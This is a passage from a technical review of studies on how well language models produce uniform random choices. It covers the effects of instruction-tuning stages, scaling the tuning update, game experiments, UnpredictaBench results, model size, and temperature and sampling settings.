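The preference for odd numbers is harder to measure. A model that avoids round numbers and nearly always answers 17 will give mostly odd numbers, even if oddness itself has no influence on its choices. Ansari therefore removed the ends of the range, the multiples of 5 and each model's most common answer before comparing odd with even. On the range 1 to 100, 27 of 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format still favoured odd numbers. On the ranges 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, only 21 of 33 did, which chance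 could explain.

Some of these habits resemble human ones. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this survey and three earlier studies, 28 per cent of 1,770 people chose 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people look for an answer that seems spontaneous, which rules out the ends, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3, and leaves only 7.

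Tuned models only partly fit this account. They avoid the ends of the range but not the midpoint, since most favour 3 when choosing from 1 to 5. The account also doesn't cover round numbers. Ansari suggests that the text used for tuning may carry human habits, but did not test this, explaining that the text is not public for any of the models. OLMo-2 may be an exception, because Jang and colleagues describe its full training pipeline as released. Someone could search its tuning data for requests for random numbers and count how often each number is given.

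Tuning does not make all models favour the same number. On the range 1 to 30, the probability of 17 rose in ten of Ansari's 15 pairs of base and tuned models and fell in the other five. In Qwen3-1.7B it fell from five times the uniform probability to about a hundredth of the uniform probability. Only three of the 15 models kept the same modal answer after tuning. Ansari concludes that the tuned model's modal answer can't be predicted from the base model, which is true for this range but less so for shorter ones. On the range 1 to 10, 7 was already the modal answer in 11 of 16 base models, and tuning mostly strengthened that preference. West and Potts also found that 7 was base Llama's most common answer before any tuning.

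### The stages of tuning

Developers usually tune a model in several stages, and any of them could harm its ability to choose at random. To find the cause, Jang and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of three models with different training. They made 200 independent calls for each of five target distributions, two of them uniform.

| Model | TV, 1–5, base | TV, 1–5, tuned | TV, coin, base | TV, coin, tuned |
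|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.80 | about 0.10 | 0.50 |

Base Llama's coin flips split about 110 to 90, and a fair coin would split at least that unevenly almost one time in five. Tuned Qwen gave the same answer every time on both tasks.

The base models may choose evenly partly by default, rather than because they are following the instruction. Two of the other targets were unequal splits over five numbers, and a model that always chose uniformly would have a TV of 0.40 from one and 0.30 from the other. The base models scored between 0.30 and 0.37 on both, so they did little better than such a model. They did adjust to a 70/30 target with two options, where an even split would give a TV of 0.20. Tuning helped in one case, lowering Llama's TV on that target from 0.15 to 0.02.

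Mistral's choices became much less even after tuning. Its developers describe that tuning as supervised fine-tuning only, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Many other models also go through reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of replies that earn a high score. Since Mistral didn't, reinforcement learning can't be the only cause of the unevenness.

Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B after each stage of its tuning to see where the damage builds up. They also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base model as the tuned version of Qwen2.5. It was then trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning.

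| Model | Mean TV over the five targets |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 0.236 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| after preference training | 0.411 |
| after reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.540 |

The preference training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. The last rise is small, but the stages came in the same order in a second run with a different random seed. Qwen2.5-Coder had a great deal of further training without its choices becoming less even, so something about instruction tuning in particular must be what makes choices less even.

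### Scaling the tuning update

Base and tuned models usually receive different prompts, so a difference between them might come from the prompt instead of the training. Jang and colleagues removed this problem by varying the strength of the tuning while keeping the prompt fixed. They subtracted each of the base model's parameters from the corresponding parameter of the tuned model. The list of differences, τ, is the tuning update. They then built new models with the parameters

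θ = θ(base) + α × τ

α = 0 gives the base model, and α = 1 gives the tuned one. Values in between apply part of the update, and 1.25 extends it a quarter past the tuned model. The table also shows the average probability of the most likely answer.

| α | OLMo-2, mean TV | OLMo-2, modal answer | Qwen2.5, mean TV | Qwen2.5, modal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
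| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

The OLMo-2 column covers only supervised fine-tuning, while the Qwen2.5 column covers all of its tuning. Every row uses the same prompt, so the rise in TV must come from the parameters. Tuned Qwen2.5 had a TV of 0.459 with this prompt and 0.540 with its normal chat prompt, so the change of prompt accounts for about a quarter of the original gap between the base and tuned models. For OLMo-2, changing the prompt made almost no difference.

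Applying half the update (α = 0.5) raises TV by only about a fifth of its full increase in OLMo-2 and about a third in Qwen2.5. A half-tuned model might therefore be a reasonable compromise, but the experiment did not measure how well such a model follows instructions in general.

These experiments can't identify which part of instruction tuning causes the harm. OLMo-2's stages build on one another, so no version had preference training without supervised fine-tuning first, and the effect of one may depend on the other. Each stage also changes both the training data and the training method. Scaling the update scales everything in it together, including the chat format, the style of the replies and any bias towards particular numbers. The published figures for the stages and for the scaling are averages over five targets, so they don't show whether the two uniform targets followed the same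 pattern.

Jang and colleagues suggest why scoring replies one at a time would cause collapse. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the others, a model gets the highest average score by always giving it. If all answers score the same, repeating one doesn't lower the score, so nothing pushes the model back towards an even spread. This can't explain Mistral, whose tuning used no scores. Supervised fine-tuning might have a similar effect if the examples pair each request with a single reply, because the model then learns to put its probability on one answer per prompt.

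### Games and other distributions

West and Potts also had a program play two games against their models. In rock-paper-scissors, the program read the model's probabilities before each move and played whatever beat the model's most likely choice. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

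| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly uniform player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1, base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Tulu is a publicly documented tuning recipe whose full version combines supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Much as with OLMo-2, randomness fell clearly after supervised fine-tuning, fell again after DPO and changed little after that. The base model also did best in both games among the 8-billion-parameter versions.

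The games test compliance less directly than the number task because the prompts explained the game and listed earlier rounds but did not tell the models to choose evenly. All the tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, so they were reacting to the history of the game. The base model showed no such consistent pattern.

Results on a wider set of distributions are less clear. In *UNPREDICTABENCH*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) asked models for single draws from many kinds of random process, described in words or in computer code. They made 100 calls per problem, and a model passed if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject its answers as draws from the target distribution. The base versions of three small models passed 17 per cent (Qwen3.5-2B), 11 per cent (Llama-3.2-1B) and 18 per cent (Ministral-3-3B) of problems.

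Abaskohi and colleagues write that tuning slightly improved all three models, but their separate results for text and code problems don't support this. Weighting these results by the number of problems gives the tuned versions about 13, 7 and 19 per cent, which is worse for two models and barely better for the third. Other measures in the paper are also mixed. Most of the targets are not uniform, and base models sometimes give impossible values, such as a number outside the permitted range. Tuning reduces those errors but also narrows the spread of answers, so it can help or hurt when the target isn't uniform.

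### The claim that language models cannot be random

A much stronger claim comes from Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, which opens with the statement that language models "cannot be random". The paper measures how far a model's next-token probabilities are from uniform over its entire vocabulary. Its measure, entropic deviation, is

ED = 1 − H / log V

where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. ED is 0 if every token is equally likely and 1 if one token has all the probability. Hryszko averaged it over texts of about 500 tokens. Three large models of the usual design, the transformer, scored about 0.30 even when the prompt was empty or nonsense, and instructions to be random did not bring the score near zero.

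This is weak evidence about whether a model can choose evenly from a list, because doing so requires the model to be very far from uniform over its vocabulary. Suppose a model with 150,000 tokens is told to choose evenly among A, B, C and D, and gives each a probability of exactly one quarter. It follows the instruction perfectly, but its ED is 1 − log 4 / log 150,000, or 0.88. A model with an ED of 0 would give one of the four letters only about once in 37,500 tries.

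The three transformers were also all instruction-tuned, and Hryszko acknowledges that base models might behave differently. Base models are the best evidence against the claim that language models in general can't choose evenly. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, for example, gave its most likely number from 1 to 30 a probability of 0.045, compared with 0.033 for a uniform choice. That is close enough to uniform that 100 calls would probably not reveal the bias.

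The measurements look doubtful. Hryszko reports that ED varied within each text with an average standard deviation of 0.44. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.30, the largest possible standard deviation is 0.46. ED must therefore have been close to 0 or 1 at nearly every position, and at about 70 per cent of positions the probabilities must have been almost uniform over the whole vocabulary. Text produced that way would be gibberish, so the low values may reflect an error in how the software recorded the probabilities.

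### Fine-tuning on every valid answer

If training causes the collapse, different training might reverse it. Jang and colleagues propose two changes but did not test them. The first is to score groups of replies together, so that repeating an answer is no longer rewarded. The shutdown research described earlier similarly shrinks the reward each time an agent repeats a run length. The second is to train the model to match the distribution stated in the instruction.

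Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, had already tried matching a distribution. Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model one right answer and penalises it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave that answer. The model does best by putting all its probability there. Zhang and colleagues instead applied the penalty to every valid answer and weighted each by the probability it should have:

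loss = −Σ p*(y) log p(y)

Here p*(y) is the target probability of answer y, and p(y) is the model's. For a fair coin, a model that gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1 has a loss of −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1, or 1.20. A model that gives each side 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. Giving any option very little probability makes the loss large, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Each answer has to end with a stop token, for the same reason that enumeration needs a stop factor. Without it, 1 could never be less likely than 17, because 17 begins with 1.

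The researchers trained three chat models of the time on a request for a random number from 1 to 10, for at most 50 steps. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here less than 0.1 per cent of the total. The table shows the entropy, in nats, of 1,000 answers. A uniform choice has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30.

| Model | Before | After |
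|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 1.16 | 2.28 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.07 | 2.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.88 | 2.30 |

After training, all three models produced all ten numbers in 1,000 calls, which none had done before. Some bias could remain, since a model that chose five of the numbers 12 per cent of the time each and the other five 8 per cent each would also have an entropy of 2.28. But that model's total variation distance (TV) from uniform would be only 0.10, compared with a median of 0.736 for Ansari's tuned models on the same range.

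That model comparison is a little unfair, because these models were tested on the same prompt they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Llama-2 on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100 and tested it with new wordings and new ranges, such as 1 to 45. Its choices were still nearly uniform. The researchers calculated entropy separately for each of five wordings before averaging, so the uniformity did not come from pooling prompts that each skewed towards a different number.

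The effect also carried over to subjects left out of training. The researchers trained a model on five of six kinds of request, including names, fruits, dates and occupations, and tested it on the sixth. Answers became more varied in every case, though for fruits and African countries the gain was clearly smaller than when the model was trained on that task. After training on all six, Llama-2 also wrote more varied fictional biographies, a task it had not been trained on. Out of 1,000 characters, the number named Evelyn fell from 284 to 11. The gender split remained uneven, with 762 women, down from 966.

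Scores on a general test of conversation hardly changed. The main drawback is that the method needs a list, or at least a sample, of valid answers, and many open-ended requests have no such list.

### Hard and soft targets

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such lists by training on mathematics alone. They fine-tuned 12 models on 1,988 prompts to produce single random numbers from 24 families of distributions, such as the uniform and the bell curve. They then tested whether the skill carried over to ordinary language and to 12 families the models had not been trained on.

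They compared two ways of teaching the same target. Soft-target training tells the model the correct probability of every possible next token. In the earlier example of a number from 1 to 30 written digit by digit, it would specify 11/30 for a first digit of 1 and 1/30 for a first digit of 7. The penalty at each step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ q(v) log [q(v) / π(v)]

where q(v) is the correct probability of token v and π(v) is the model's. It is zero only when the two match.

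In hard-target training, a computer draws one number from the distribution, and the model trains on it as if it were the right answer. Averaged over many draws, this has the same effect as training on soft targets, but with more noise. A single example wrongly trains the model to favor one number, such as 17, but the next draw for the same prompt will probably be different, and over many draws about 11 in 30 will begin with a 1.

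Hard targets needed about ten times as many training steps, 1,988 against 189. Both methods were still quick, with median training times of 18 minutes and 2 minutes on four graphics processors. With the same number of steps, the two methods produced statistically indistinguishable results. Hard-target training is ordinary fine-tuning with well-chosen examples, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to destroy randomness if the same prompt appears with properly varied answers.

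Both methods typically cut the error to between a half and a quarter of its original size on families the models had not practised. The error is the average distance between the model's answers, sorted by size, and where they should lie, divided by the width of the target distribution. The improvement also held in a test with four rewordings of the prompt, where a trained model's worst result was better than the original model's best.

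### Transfer to ordinary language, and its costs

The training tasks all asked for numbers from a named distribution, so choosing evenly from a list or naming a random city was new to the models. The table compares five models before and after soft-target training. "Different answers" is the share of distinct replies when the researchers sent the same open-ended request, such as one for a random animal, 100 times. TV is measured on the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions that the model wrote, after a prompt that encouraged an even spread over A, B, C and D. "General ability" combines scores on five standard tests, with a maximum of 1.

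| Model | Different answers | TV, answer position | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11% → 49% | 0.284 → 0.184 | 0.682 → 0.719 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6% → 40% | 0.284 → 0.315 | 0.716 → 0.677 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% → 73% | 0.166 → 0.061 | 0.463 → 0.332 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36% → 19% | 0.066 → 0.187 | 0.480 → 0.463 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57% → 45% | 0.374 → no valid questions | 0.360 → 0.302 |

After training, variety rose significantly in 8 of the 12 models and fell in three small ones. But a model can give more varied answers and still choose unevenly. When asked for a random day of the week, Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday about 80 per cent of the time before training and about 40 per cent after it, while a uniform choice would give 14 per cent.

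Of these tests, the multiple-choice one comes closest to telling a model to choose uniformly. Soft-target training significantly improved the balance in four models but made seven models worse at writing valid questions. GPT-OSS-20B's low TV is misleading because it covers only valid questions, and the share of questions that were valid had dropped sharply.

General ability fell in most models, most clearly on arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues think practising very short answers may make models less likely to write out their working. The larger Qwen and Gemma models mostly lost less ability, and some improved. The models' ability to predict ordinary text stayed the same or improved in nearly every case, so the training did not simply flatten all their probabilities.

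On the mathematical distributions, the new training matched the target probabilities much more closely than the older method from 2024. On the open-ended tasks that Zhang and colleagues designed, each method did better on two of four models when the models had not been trained on the task being tested. No method has yet produced even choices on every kind of task without some drawback. For numbers from a stated distribution, Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator, which is exact and cheaper. They consider fine-tuning more useful for requests such as "name a random city", where nobody has written down the options.

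## Whether larger models comply better

There is no good evidence that larger models choose more evenly when they answer directly. In some families the smallest model is the closest to uniform, and leading commercial models can be as biased as small ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave 47 in every call when Jang and colleagues asked it for a number from 1 to 100. Larger models keep more reliably to the permitted answers, but complying also requires choosing uniformly among them.

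### Four families of small models

Ansari's enumeration of requests for a random integer from 1 to 30 includes four families of tuned models in more than one size. The table shows each model's TV from uniform and its parameter count in billions (B). The highest possible TV is 0.967.

| Family | Under 1B | 1B to 2B | 3B to 4B | 7B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.504 (0.6B) | 0.960 (1.7B) | 0.946 (4B) | 0.924 (8B) |
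| Qwen2.5 | 0.626 (0.5B) | 0.739 (1.5B) | 0.910 (3B) | 0.784 (7B) |
| Llama 3 | – | 0.645 (1B) | 0.561 (3B) | 0.623 (8B) |
| Gemma 3 | – | 0.964 (1B) | 0.966 (4B) | – |

In both Qwen families, the smallest model came closest to uniform. The three Llama models differed little, and not in order of size, and both Gemma models nearly always gave one answer. The base versions showed no consistent trend with size either. The largest base model was the closest to uniform in the Qwen2.5 family (TV 0.110) but the furthest from it in the Qwen3 family (TV 0.475).

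Ansari declines to report a size effect because models of different sizes also differ in their tokenisers, training data, architecture and tuning. Writing 17 as one token is a different task from writing a 1 and then a 7. A developer may also tune its small and large models on different examples, and tuning greatly changes how a model chooses. The 1B and 3B Llama models are from version 3.2, while the 8B model is from version 3.1.

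These other differences can matter more than size. SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-1.7B have the same number of parameters, but their tuned versions have TVs of 0.260 and 0.960.

How models within a family rank can also depend on the prompt format. The TVs in the table come from replies that Ansari started with "Answer: ", and they fall slightly with size from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B. Without that opening, the TVs of the same three models rise with size, from 0.921 to 0.926 to 0.943.

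Qwen3-0.6B's low TV doesn't mean it follows the instruction well. Without the opening, its valid mass was only 0.211, compared with almost exactly 1 for the three larger Qwen3 models. The larger models were much better at replying with only a number, but not at making the number random.

### The same tuning at two sizes

West and Potts removed several of these confounds by comparing the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using the base model and the same four tuning recipes at both sizes. In the number task described earlier, the 70B version was further from uniform in all five cases. Every model gave the same number of valid answers, so the chi-square distances are comparable. However, to fit the 70B models on their computers, the researchers ran only those models in FP8, a format that stores numbers less precisely, and this may have altered the probabilities.

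The two games in the same paper give the opposite result. The table compares the 8B models' net scores (percentage of rounds won minus percentage lost) with the 70B scores given earlier. A perfectly uniform player would score 0.0 in one game and 71.4 in the other.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
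| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own tuned version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

West and Potts write that larger models had no reliable advantage in their later experiments, as in the number task. But the larger model did better in both games in four of the five versions, although the DPO version's gain in rock-paper-scissors is small enough to be due to chance. Only Meta's own tuned version got worse with size. The game prompts did not tell the models to choose evenly, so the larger models may have done better because they were better at working out that they should be unpredictable. That ability would not necessarily help when the prompt already asks for a uniform choice.

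*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* covers a wider range of sizes. The researchers used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They told each model how often a coin lands on heads and read the probabilities it gave to heads and tails. Model size made no substantial difference to how close these probabilities were to the stated odds. This is a clean comparison of sizes but weak evidence about compliance, because base models are not trained to follow instructions. The other base models in the study mostly gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated odds.

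Hryszko found that next-token probabilities were more concentrated in models with 27 to 70 billion parameters than in models with 3.8 to 8 billion. But concentration is weak evidence about how models choose among options, for the reasons given earlier. The results for the smaller models also came from a pilot study, and among those models concentration did not rise steadily with size.

### Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters

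Gu and colleagues conclude that larger or more advanced models do not fix the problem. They asked Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro to choose uniformly from the digits 0 to 9, with 1,024 independent calls to each, and all four failed the chi-square test. The models reasoned before answering, so the experiment did not test direct answers. Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models, so only the two Qwen models can be compared by size.

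The p-value was about 10⁻²³⁵ for Qwen3-32B and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the other three models. As the earlier coin example showed, a p-value is a poor guide to the size of a bias, so these figures don't mean that the larger Qwen model is vastly better than the smaller one. But we can work back from them to the bias, because for n calls and N options the chi-square statistic is

χ² = n × N × Σ (p(i) − 1/N)²

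where p(i) is the share of answers that went to option i.

Qwen3-32B's p-value implies a statistic of about 1,120, which makes it slightly more uneven than a model that chose evenly among only five of the ten digits, which would score 1,024. Qwen3-8B's p-value was below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so it was at least about as uneven as a model that uses only four digits. It may have been much more uneven, because a model that always gave the same digit would also have a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The larger model was more even on this task, but the p-values don't show by how much.

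The same researchers also asked for decimals between 0 and 1. For both Qwen models, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values correspond to a largest gap of about 0.35, so quadrupling the parameter count made almost no difference.

### UnpredictaBench

The broadest comparison of large and small models comes from UnpredictaBench, the June 2026 benchmark that Abaskohi and colleagues also used to compare base and tuned models. Of its 448 tasks, 238 describe a random process in words and 160 present one as a Python program. Another 30 describe practical situations, such as several copies of a database racing to answer a request, and 20 require a random shuffle of a short list. The tasks cover 40 probability distributions, most of them not uniform.

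The main score, KS@N, is the percentage of tasks on which a model's N independent answers pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against 10,000 draws from the true process. A pass requires a p-value of at least 0.0001. The standard N is 100, and a true random generator passes every task.

This standard is lenient. With 100 answers, a model passes if the largest gap between its answers and the true distribution is below about 0.22. A model told to flip a fair coin would pass with 70 heads in 100 flips.

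The table shows scores with reasoning switched off. The shuffling percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 19, so the last column gives the number passed.

| Model | KS@100, all tasks | Shuffling tasks passed, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.06% | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.51% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.56% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 17.67% | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 3.14% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3.36% | 1 |
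| Nemotron 3 30B | 20.83% | 6 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 32.64% | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.60% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.90% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.18% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70% | 0 |

The overall score rises with size in Nvidia's Nemotron family and falls steeply with size in Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5-2B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, scored far higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4, but a gap of 2.5 points on 448 tasks could easily be due to chance.

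A higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at choosing evenly, because most tasks also require it to work out the distribution. Judging by the percentages, Llama 70B passed about 45 more tasks than Llama 8B, including 31 Python programs but only one shuffling task. The larger Llama may simply be better at reading code.

Abaskohi and colleagues report results for uniform distributions only as averages over all models, so these results can't show whether larger models did better. The average KS@100 was 16.5 per cent for whole numbers and 13.5 per cent for continuous ranges, compared with 43.0 per cent for processes with two outcomes, such as a coin flip.

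Of the benchmark tasks with results for each model, the shuffling tasks come closest to an instruction to choose uniformly. One prompt lists "first", "second" and "third" and asks for a possible "uniform random shuffle". The lists have at most five items. The researchers convert each shuffled list into a series of numbers and test only the first number, which depends only on which item the model put first. A model could therefore pass if it put each item first equally often, even if it always left the rest in the same order.

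Small models did best on this measure. Qwen3.5-2B passed seven tasks and the 35B model passed none, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Llama 1B and Llama 8B is less certain because there are few tasks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none, even though a model shuffling three items can put the same item first in half its replies and still pass.

Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that some large models score poorly because they use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, about 3 billion of the 35 billion in the middle Qwen3.5 model. They think such a model may keep using the same parts for similar prompts, which would make its answers less varied. But Nemotron 3 120B also has this design and got the highest score, so the design alone can't explain the low scores.

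Invalid answers also complicate the comparison. The researchers discard them and repeat the call up to five times. On the practical situations, Llama 1B needed at least one retry in 69 per cent of calls, compared with 18 per cent for Llama 8B and 4 per cent for Llama 70B. Llama 1B passed 59 per cent of these tasks, more than any other model, but that score excludes its many invalid replies. The shuffling results avoid this problem because retries were rare for every model.

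### What a clean test of size would need

A clean test would use one family of models with at least four or five sizes, from under 1 billion parameters to 70 billion or more. Two sizes, as in the Llama comparison, can show a difference but not a trend. All the models would need the same tokeniser, training data, tuning recipe and numerical precision. The Pythia models meet most of these conditions but stop at 12 billion parameters, and someone would have to tune them all in the same way.

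Each model size would also need several tuning runs with different random seeds, because a single run might by chance produce an unusually strong preference for one option, which would look like an effect of size.

The prompts should state that every option is equally likely and include coin flips, numbers and lists in rotated order. Using several wordings would show whether a difference between model sizes holds when the prompt changes. For the three larger Qwen3 models, it did not. For each prompt, researchers could calculate the total variation distance (TV) and the valid mass by enumeration.

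A test of whether larger models choose more uniformly would have to be run with reasoning off, and the prompt should not supply a random number. Gu and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models are better at turning a supplied random number into a fair choice, but that tests how well a model follows a procedure using randomness from outside it.

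## Temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the sampling temperature helps even out a model's answers if its bias toward one answer is mild. If the bias is strong, the temperature needed is so high that the model stops giving valid answers.

### How temperature changes the odds

Because temperature divides every token's score, two one-token answers whose scores differ by a gap of g nats have these odds at temperature T:

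odds = e^(g/T)

Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds. A model that answers heads 85 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 would do so about 70 per cent of the time at 2. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which turns a 60/40 split into 69/31.

Jang and colleagues measured gaps of more than 14 nats in GPT-4o on some targets. The table shows how temperature affects a gap of 14 nats. The last column is based on a hypothetical vocabulary with 100,000 other tokens, each scoring 30 nats below the first answer.

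| Temperature | Odds of the first answer against the second | First answer's share of the two | Valid mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 million to 1 | 99.9999% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1,097 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.97 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 94.3% | 0.004 |
| 17 | 2.3 to 1 | 69.5% | 0.00008 |
| 100 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.5% | 0.00003 |

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2, at which the second answer has less than one chance in a thousand of being chosen. Jang and colleagues calculate that a 70/30 split would need a temperature near 17. No temperature gives an exactly even split if the two scores differ, because the ratio of the probabilities, e^(g/T), equals 1 only when the score gap g is zero. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together, but coming within one percentage point of 50/50 would take a temperature of about 350.

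The probability of a valid answer collapses because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities across the whole vocabulary, not only across the permitted answers. Each wrong token is still less likely than either answer, but there are so many wrong tokens that together they take nearly all the probability. At a temperature of 17, the model in the table would give one of its two answers about once in 12,000 replies. Longer required formats are even more likely to fail, since one stray token anywhere can make the reply invalid.

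In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that their original chat models needed a temperature above 10 to match the entropy of the versions they had fine-tuned to choose evenly. They note that people rarely use temperatures above 1 because the text degenerates.

### Answers made of several tokens

Temperature acts on each token separately, so, as Ansari points out, we can't find the probability of 17 at a new temperature by rescaling its old probability as a whole. Changing the temperature can therefore bias a model that was perfectly uniform. A model that writes numbers from 1 to 30 digit by digit and gives each number exactly 1/30 at a temperature of 1 has to start with "1" eleven times as often as with "7". At a temperature of 2, that ratio shrinks to √11, or about 3.3. The answer 7 then comes up 7.1 per cent of the time and 17 only 2.1 per cent, and the total variation distance from uniform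 rises from 0 to 0.26. At a temperature of 0.5, 7 becomes too rare instead, coming up only 0.4 per cent of the time.

Temperature also affects any text that comes before the answer. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), which uses a language model to simulate shoppers choosing between brands, found that temperatures below 1 exaggerated the leading brand's share and temperatures above 1 evened out the shares. It also notes that the sampler uses the temperature from the first token. Temperature leaves the model's scores for any given text unchanged, but it can change the opening, and a different opening can change the probabilities of the final answer.

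### Sweeps of the settings

Gu and colleagues tested whether any ordinary sampling setting would make Qwen3 models choose uniformly. They started from the recommended temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20, then changed one setting at a time. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The researchers tried temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p values from 0.1 to 1 (at 1, top-p has no effect), and top-k values from 10 to 10,000 and no limit. The p-values for the hypothesis that the choices were uniform stayed close to zero throughout.

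Higher temperatures brought the answers somewhat closer to uniform, so the researchers also tried 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 10. The tests still rejected uniformity, and the models increasingly failed to put a number inside the required box. In the plotted results for digits from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B still favoured 5 and 7 at a temperature of 2, much as it had at 0.2.

These p-values don't show how much bias remained. With 1,024 calls, the test would reject uniformity for a model that chose five of the digits 11.3 per cent of the time each and the other five 8.7 per cent each, a total variation distance (TV) of only 0.065 from uniform. The models also reasoned before answering, so flattening the probabilities of the final token may have changed little.

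Other models also respond weakly to temperature. At a temperature of 2, for example, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in all of Coronado-Blázquez's English calls. When Jang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 on 13 survey questions, its total variation distance from real public opinion fell only from 0.490 to 0.463. Changing top-p between 0.5 and 1 made almost no difference. The public's answers were not uniformly distributed, but a model that repeats one answer would have moved closer to them if raising the temperature had spread out its answers much.

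### How much bias top-p and top-k add

Top-p and top-k can only remove options, so they can't make a choice among one-token options more uniform. They can also make a perfectly uniform model less so. If a model gives each of 100 one-token numbers a probability of 0.01, a top-p of 0.95 removes five of them, which produces a total variation distance (TV) from uniform of 0.05. A top-k of 20 removes 80, for a TV of 0.80. It is better to switch both off when the goal is a uniform choice.

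For models that are already biased, top-p matters much less. Ansari found that, at a temperature of 1 and on the range 1 to 30, a top-p of 0.95 added a median of 0.035 to TV, and never more than 0.082. Without top-p, the tuned models had a median TV of 0.739, so most of the bias is in the model's own probabilities. The effect is small partly because a top-p of 0.95 discards at most 5 per cent of the probability at each token.

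Lower temperatures can add much more bias to a model that still spreads its answers. With no truncation, Qwen3-0.6B gave its most common number 35.8 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 57.9 per cent at 0.7. Adding a top-p of 0.95 at the lower temperature raised the share to 79.9 per cent and left only five of the 30 numbers possible. These shares cover only the model's valid answers, which were a minority of its replies. Even so, a study run at a low default temperature may be measuring bias from the sampler as well as from the model.

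### Token probabilities and requested frequencies

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, compared the frequencies a prompt requests with the token probabilities a model uses to produce them. They gave eight models a target distribution, asked each for a list of hundreds of numbers in one reply, and read the probabilities at each position in the list. The flatter of their two targets was 20 per cent for the number 4 and 10 per cent for each of the other digits from 1 to 9.

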